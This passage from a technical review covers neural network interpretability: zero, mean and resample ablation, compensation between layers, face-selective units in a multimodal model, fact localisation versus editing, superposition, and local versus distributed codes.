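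Selected units may also be more active than random ones, so removing them would have a larger effect. A stricter control would match the random units to the selected ones by the average size of their contributions as well as by layer.

### Zero, mean and negative ablation

"Removing" a unit can mean several things. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on prompts about its target and averages 2 on ordinary text, and w is the vector it writes.

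| Intervention | New activation on the target | Change on the target | Change on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0 | −10w | −2w |
| Set to the mean | 2 | −8w | 0 on average |
| Multiply by −3 | −30 | −40w | −8w |

Mean ablation removes only what distinguishes the target from everything else. Zero ablation also removes the neuron's baseline, which later layers may rely on for any input. Negative ablation pushes the model in the opposite direction. In this example, it disturbs ordinary text as much as mean ablation disturbs the target, so its effects on the model's other abilities need the strictest check.

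In convolutional networks, Morcos and colleagues found that setting channels to their mean activation did more damage than setting them to zero. This is probably because many channels are inactive for most images, so later layers often receive zeros but seldom receive a constant low activation at every position.

Resample ablation avoids artificial values by replacing an activation with the one the model produces for another input. The results vary with the replacement input, so researchers have to average over several. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 15 replacement prompts each time.

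### When later layers compensate

McGrath and colleagues measured the importance of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is the change in the answer's score when the layer's output changes and everything else stays frozen. Its total effect is the change when later layers can respond. The difference is compensation:

total effect = direct effect + change in what later layers contribute.

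For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct contribution, even though removal should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When the team removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 began to contribute more to the same answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that contributed 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

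Removing an early layer, by contrast, had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because early layers influence the answer through later ones.

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, so it is unclear how much compensation follows the loss of a few neurons. Still, a weak ablation result is poor evidence that a unit does nothing. Repeating the ablation with the later layers frozen at their normal outputs would help, because a much larger drop would mean that those layers had been compensating. Removing likely backup units at the same time would also help, because Liu and colleagues found two groups of relation neurons that could each compensate for the loss of the other.

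The network can similarly counteract an attempt to drive a unit. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in many language models each layer partly reverses the previous layer's output, and that the reversal grows roughly in proportion to the strength of that output. They suggest that this is why steering a model often takes extreme amplification. An attempt to drive a unit may therefore fail because the push was too weak, or succeed only through activations that never occur in normal use.

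### A face region that researchers suppressed and drove

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* tests both suppressing and driving units in its model, Topo-Omni. Topo-Omni starts from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which takes video, sound and text, and is trained further as a topographic network, in which neighbouring units respond alike. After every transformer layer, the residual stream passes through a matrix onto a simulated sheet of cortex and then back.

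The localiser that picked out the model's 339 face units compared videos of faces with videos of objects. The units preferred faces only weakly, with a d′ of 0.36. If responses are normally distributed, a unit with this d′ responds more to a face than to something else about 60% of the time. The units' average responses to ten kinds of stimulus still correlated at 0.88 with those of the human fusiform face area.

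To change the units, the team first calculated a face vector,

v = (mean activation for faces) − (mean activation for the other categories),

and then added a multiple of it to the chosen units. A positive multiple drives them and a negative one suppresses them. Suppressing the top 10% of face units reduced the model's ability to identify faces to almost nothing, and left its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Suppressing the units for those other categories hardly affected faces. When the team drove 15% of the face units, the model reported a face for nearly every input. (If the percentages refer to the 339 units, these are groups of about 34 and 51.) Driving the body, scene and object units had similar but much weaker effects.

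The team concludes that the face units are necessary and sufficient for perceiving faces. The effects are impressive for units with such weak individual preferences, but they don't quite support that conclusion.

Suppression here means subtracting a vector, which is closer to negative ablation than to switching units off. If the model had to choose among four categories, it would still be right about a quarter of the time by guessing, even with no information about faces. Accuracy near zero therefore suggests that the intervention steered the model away from the answer "face". Better tests of necessity would be to set the same units to their mean activation, or to ask the suppressed model whether two photographs show the same person.

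The controls, which were regions for other categories, show that the effect is specific to faces. But the team describes no comparison with random units from the same layers, so we can't tell whether these units matter more than others. A fair comparison would change the random units by the same total amount. Adding the face vector to them would not do this, because its entries are small for units that don't prefer faces.

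Driving the units made the model answer "face". Asking it to describe the person's age or hair could help determine whether driving them also produced anything like the percept of a face.

Topo-Omni also shows that where selective units are found depends on where one searches. The team restricted the visual localisers to the vision encoder after the fact, following the practice in brain imaging. Without that restriction, units selective for visual categories also appeared in the language module, which makes sense because it receives everything the vision encoder passes on. Hardly any appeared in the audio encoder. So the 339 units are the face units of the vision encoder, not of the whole model. Suppressing units in the encoder would also deprive any face units in the language module of their input, so the experiment can't show which of the two groups produces the answer.

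The spatial training probably didn't create the selectivity. A version of Topo-Omni without it had a similar number of selective units, with similarly strong selectivity, but they were scattered over the sheet. A layer profile of Topo-Omni would still be hard to interpret because the layers lie side by side on the sheet, and spatial training can make units on either side of a layer boundary respond alike. This could blur a peak in the profile.

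### Whether selective units matter

The main dispute about selective units began when Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's selectivity, measured with the CCMAS formula, with the damage done by removing the unit. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, so selective units mattered hardly more than others. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so selective units mattered less. In an ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

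Pooling the layers probably accounts for part of the negative result, because selectivity rose with depth while the damage from removing units fell. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation layer by layer, they found that it came mostly from the early layers and was absent in the later ones. Gale and colleagues' later criticism of CCMAS applies here too. However, Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which also counts the information a unit carries about several classes.

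Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Averaged over 365 classes, a 50-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

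In the same network, removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the class most affected by its removal. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made a negligible difference. Zhou and colleagues seem to have used the same pictures to choose these units and to measure the drops, which inflates the figures somewhat. Prince and colleagues used separate halves of their test pictures for the two steps and still found large drops.

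Both sets of results can be right, because a unit can be vital to one class and irrelevant to the other 364 classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar mixture, with some units important for most classes, some for a few and some for none. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) also treats the two studies as measuring importance differently. Measuring face recognition directly is therefore a better test of face units, because a general accuracy score will usually hide their effect.

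Ablation can't show whether a network had to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the training objective to

loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity).

A negative α penalises selectivity. In one network, the penalty raised accuracy by more than two percentage points. In another, it cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of roughly two points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network. The team also checked whether selectivity had merely shifted from single units to combinations of units, and found that this did not explain the results.

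Networks can classify images well with very little class selectivity in single units, but an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. The finding about class selectivity also covers only the classes in the training task. A unit that responds to eyes could score low for every class and still be very useful.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Research on language models has a similar problem. Researchers can change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question, and many have treated a successful edit as confirmation that they had found where the fact is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* argues that a successful edit does not show whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether the edited location is necessary for the change, or whether another would have worked better. Its best-known finding is that the components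 most involved in recalling a fact need not be the best ones to edit.

The residual stream helps explain why an edit can change a fact at a layer that had no part in recalling it. To change "Seattle" to "Boston", the edit only has to add a vector that outweighs the original one before the model produces its answer. The original fact may still be in the stream. Driving a unit has the same limitation, since it shows that the unit can control the answer, but the answer may normally come from elsewhere.

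Later work suggests that the gap between the layers that matter for recall and the layers where editing works depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, Dream, several localisation methods identified the early-to-middle layers as the most important for recall, but editing worked well over a much broader range. The rank correlation between a layer's importance for recall and its editing success was 0.33, which accounts for about 11% of the variation in the ranks.

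Localisation can be of some use for editing. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the layers identified by causal tracing in Gemma 3 with editing the last three layers. Editing the traced layers gave better results on four of five scores, with the largest gain from 70.9 to 75.0, and a worse result on the fifth. However, the last three layers are a weak baseline, and a comparison with other middle layers would have been a harder test.

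*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts have the same best layer for editing, even though the facts are very diverse. If each fact had its own location and editing worked best there, the best layer should vary more. The best editing layer therefore probably depends more on the model and the editing method than on the particular fact.

### Selective, necessary, sufficient, only carrier

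Much of the disagreement about selective units comes from treating four claims as one.

| Claim about a unit | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It is selective | Compare its responses to the target and to close alternatives | Whether the network uses it |
| It is necessary | Remove it and see whether the ability disappears | Whether it works alone |
| It is sufficient | Drive it on inputs without the target | Whether the network normally relies on it |
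| It is the only carrier | Try to decode the target from everything else, and to retrain the network without the unit | Whether a better decoder would succeed |

A localiser would find the same two units in a network that detects a face when either unit is active and in one that detects a face only when both are. Each unit is sufficient but not necessary for detection in the first network, and necessary but not sufficient in the second.

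The fourth claim is what people usually mean by a grandmother cell, and it has the least support. Some evidence supports each of the first three claims for the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, but nobody has shown that the rest of the model carries no information about Obama. In Dobs and colleagues' network, the face kernels are not the only units that carry information about who a person is, because the network could still recognise some people without them.

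### How many units it takes to recognise a face

In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) tested how much information remains when only a few randomly chosen units are kept. They drew groups from the 512 units near the output of a face-recognition network, with 50 draws for each group size, using 22,357 photographs of 3,531 people.

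| Units kept | Accuracy at identifying people (AUC) |
|---|---|
| 512 | about 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 |

The choice of which units to keep hardly mattered. If an AUC of 0.95 means that a matching pair of photographs looks more alike than a non-matching pair 95% of the time, then about 177 of the 3,530 wrong people would still, on average, rank above the right one. With two units, nearly 1,000 would.

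Other properties needed many more units. A classifier using all 512 units identified gender correctly 91.1% of the time, and its accuracy fell steadily as units were removed. The full set also estimated viewpoint, the angle of the head, to within about 7 degrees. Estimates from 32 units were no better than chance, and good estimates required nearly half of the layer.

Differences between people accounted for 69.1% of the variation in an average unit's responses, compared with 0.45% for gender and 0.20% for viewpoint. The figure for identity is slightly inflated because, with 3,531 people and only about six photographs of each, identity would account for roughly 16% of the variation even in a unit that responded at random. Correcting for this lowers the figure to about 63%, still far above the other two.

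All 512 units passed a strict test for distinguishing people. Under the rule that Wang and colleagues used, every unit in the layer would count as identity-selective, yet none represents a particular person. The units' responses were almost uncorrelated, so each adds a little new information. Wang and colleagues found many units that failed their test, but they had only 500 photographs, so the test could easily have missed a weak preference.

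Parde and colleagues found that identity, gender and viewpoint separated clearly when they analyzed the whole layer at once. They used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the responses vary along them. Identity was mostly in the first 150 directions, gender in about the next 50, and viewpoint in those after that. Each single unit mixed all three properties, so a researcher who looked only at single units could not have discovered this order.

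### Superposition

A network may represent more people than it has neurons in a layer. Knauer and Rodner point out that when there are more independent concepts than neurons, the concepts can't all have directions at right angles to one another. The network can still represent them using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. As a result, each neuron helps represent many concepts.

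It works because spaces with many dimensions have a great deal of room. Two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine similarity that averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. Suppose a model reads off one concept while k others are active at the same strength in random directions. The others add noise with a standard deviation of

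√(k/d).

With 100 other concepts active, the noise is 0.16, and a signal of 1 stands out. With 4,096, the noise is as large as the signal. So superposition can hold a huge number of concepts as long as few are active at a time. Names of people fit this condition well, because a sentence mentions very few of the people a model represents.

A layer can therefore represent thousands of people even when its count of neurons selective for a particular person is zero.

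### Why sparse autoencoders can give another profile

Sparse autoencoders, which Ferrando and colleagues used to find features for familiar names, are a way to look for these overlapping directions. Counting autoencoder features layer by layer can give a different profile from counting neurons.

A concept spread over a hundred neurons can be a single feature. Gurnee and colleagues' estimates suggest that features overlap most in the first quarter of a language model's layers, so features should outnumber selective neurons by the widest margin there.

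Researchers also often apply autoencoders to the residual stream. If a neuron in layer 3 adds a feature representing a person to the stream and nothing erases it, counting selective neurons would find it only in layer 3, but autoencoders can find it in layer 3 and every later layer. The count of autoencoder features would then stay level from layer 3 onward, while the count of neurons would peak at layer 3.

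The number of features also partly reflects the researcher's choice of how long to make the autoencoder's list, as with a quota of top-ranked neurons. A longer list may have room for a separate direction for each athlete, while a shorter one has a single direction for athletes in general.

A later layer may erase some features. Patrawala and colleagues compared the vectors that adjacent layers write and found that they point partly in opposite directions in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first wrote overall. It cancels everything in some directions and strengthens what was there in a smaller set. Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones.

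The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, where studies of language models place most units for names and relations. It is absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and from models early in training. A feature found at one layer in Llama 3 may therefore be tentative and disappear by the next, which is a reason to check whether it persists in later layers.

*SCAN* (2026) traced 1,000 facts through sparse circuits in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. The important components peaked in the shallow layers and again in the middle-to-deep layers, and about half of them were at the last token. Liu and colleagues' relation neurons, by contrast, had a single peak in the middle layers. The comparison is loose because a circuit for a whole fact has to include the subject as well as the relation.

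### One neuron, several concepts

Even the neurons that score best for a concept usually respond to others. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found this consistently in several kinds of language model. (Neuroscientists call the same property mixed selectivity, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that they have studied what it is good for, such as making a system more flexible.)

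Haider and colleagues also noticed that a neuron's activations for different concepts tend to fall in different ranges. For example, a neuron might have activations of around 8 for one concept and around 3 for another, with little overlap. Switching the neuron off would damage both concepts, while changing it only when its activation is between 7 and 9 would mostly affect the first. In their experiments, such interventions did much less harm to other concepts and to the model overall.

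This complicates the fourth step of the test above. A neuron whose removal damages a second ability may still be a precise signal for the first one within a certain range of activations. But if activations run from 0 to 10 and each concept takes up a range of 2, only five concepts fit without overlap. A neuron with hundreds of uses must have overlapping ranges, so where they overlap, identifying the concept requires the activations of other neurons.

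Knauer and Rodner used hospital data to search for grandmother cells in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. Most neurons were not selective for any diagnosis. The highest selectivity was 0.73 out of a possible 1, so they found no true grandmother cell.

### The case for local and for distributed codes

The local reading is that some units stand for particular things. Its best evidence is the size and precision of certain effects. Removing one unit among hundreds halved an image classifier's accuracy on waterfalls. Activating one neuron among half a million made Qwen2.5-7B answer questions about a person whose name was not in the prompt. If concepts were spread evenly over a layer, changing one unit should affect many things slightly, and these results would be very unlikely. The Rosetta neurons are further evidence, because they recur in separately trained models and matter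 more than their neighbours, which would be odd if single neurons were arbitrary axes. The local reading doesn't require one cell per concept, and the discoverers of concept cells never believed in that either.

On the distributed reading, a selective unit is one that happens to lie close to a direction the network uses. This explains why small random sets of units identify faces so well, why networks can learn to do without class selectivity, and why the most salient neurons have other uses. It can also explain weak ablation results. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes units in a small language model that clearly tracked whether a word was a function word such as "the" or a content word. Removing any one of them changed the predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount, because many other units carried the same feature. The paper recommends removing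 the whole direction from the layer instead of single units.

Removing units can help distinguish a local code from a distributed one. If the code is local, removing the few most selective units should destroy most of the network's ability at the task, while removing random units should do very little. If it is distributed, the damage should depend on how many units are removed and hardly at all on which ones. Zhou and colleagues' scene classifier fits the first pattern, and Parde and colleagues' face network fits the second. Both patterns can appear in one model. In Llama-2-7B, removing 50 neurons greatly affected answers to questions about constellations, but the model could still answer some questions about occupations after losing 50,000.

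Researchers have to measure how local a code is for each ability in each network. Where nobody has done so, it is safer to assume that the code is distributed, because a distributed code can include selective units, whereas a local code is hard to reconcile with the evidence from random groups of units.

### What a peak says about the other layers

A peak of face units in layer 10 makes it tempting to say that the network represents faces in layer 10. But weak preferences can add up across a layer, as in the earlier example of units for "same" and "different". Suppose one layer has 10 units with a d′ of 2 for faces and another has 1,000 units with a d′ of 0.2. If the units vary independently, the combined d′ is

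2 × √10 ≈ 6.3 and 0.2 × √1,000 ≈ 6.3.

The two layers distinguish faces from other things equally well, but at a threshold of 0.65, the first has 10 face units and the second has none.

Each layer computes its output only from the output of the layer before, so if a late layer distinguishes faces from objects, every earlier layer must contain the difference in some form, and so must the pixels. In a transformer, this holds for all the token positions taken together, because attention can move information between positions. If single units or a simple classifier don't pick up the information in a layer before the peak, that layer must still hold it in another form.

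Information can disappear after the peak, but often it doesn't. To output the name of Obama's wife, a model must still have something about Obama in its later layers, even if the neuron that responds to his name is in layer 2. Harada and Hamada's classifier could identify personality traits in the layers between the two bands of selective neurons. The best neurons that Knauer and Rodner found for four medical predictions were in layers 1, 8, 9 and 12 of 12. They take this as a hint that concepts have no preferred layer, though only the neurons in layers 8 and 12 were statistically significant.

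A low count of selective units isn't enough to show that a layer doesn't represent faces. A researcher making that claim should at least train a classifier on the whole layer and plot its accuracy next to the count. If the classifier succeeds where the count is low, the code is probably distributed. The researcher can then change the direction that the classifier uses, one layer at a time, to test whether the network still relies on that information there, as Lepori and colleagues did for "same" and "different".
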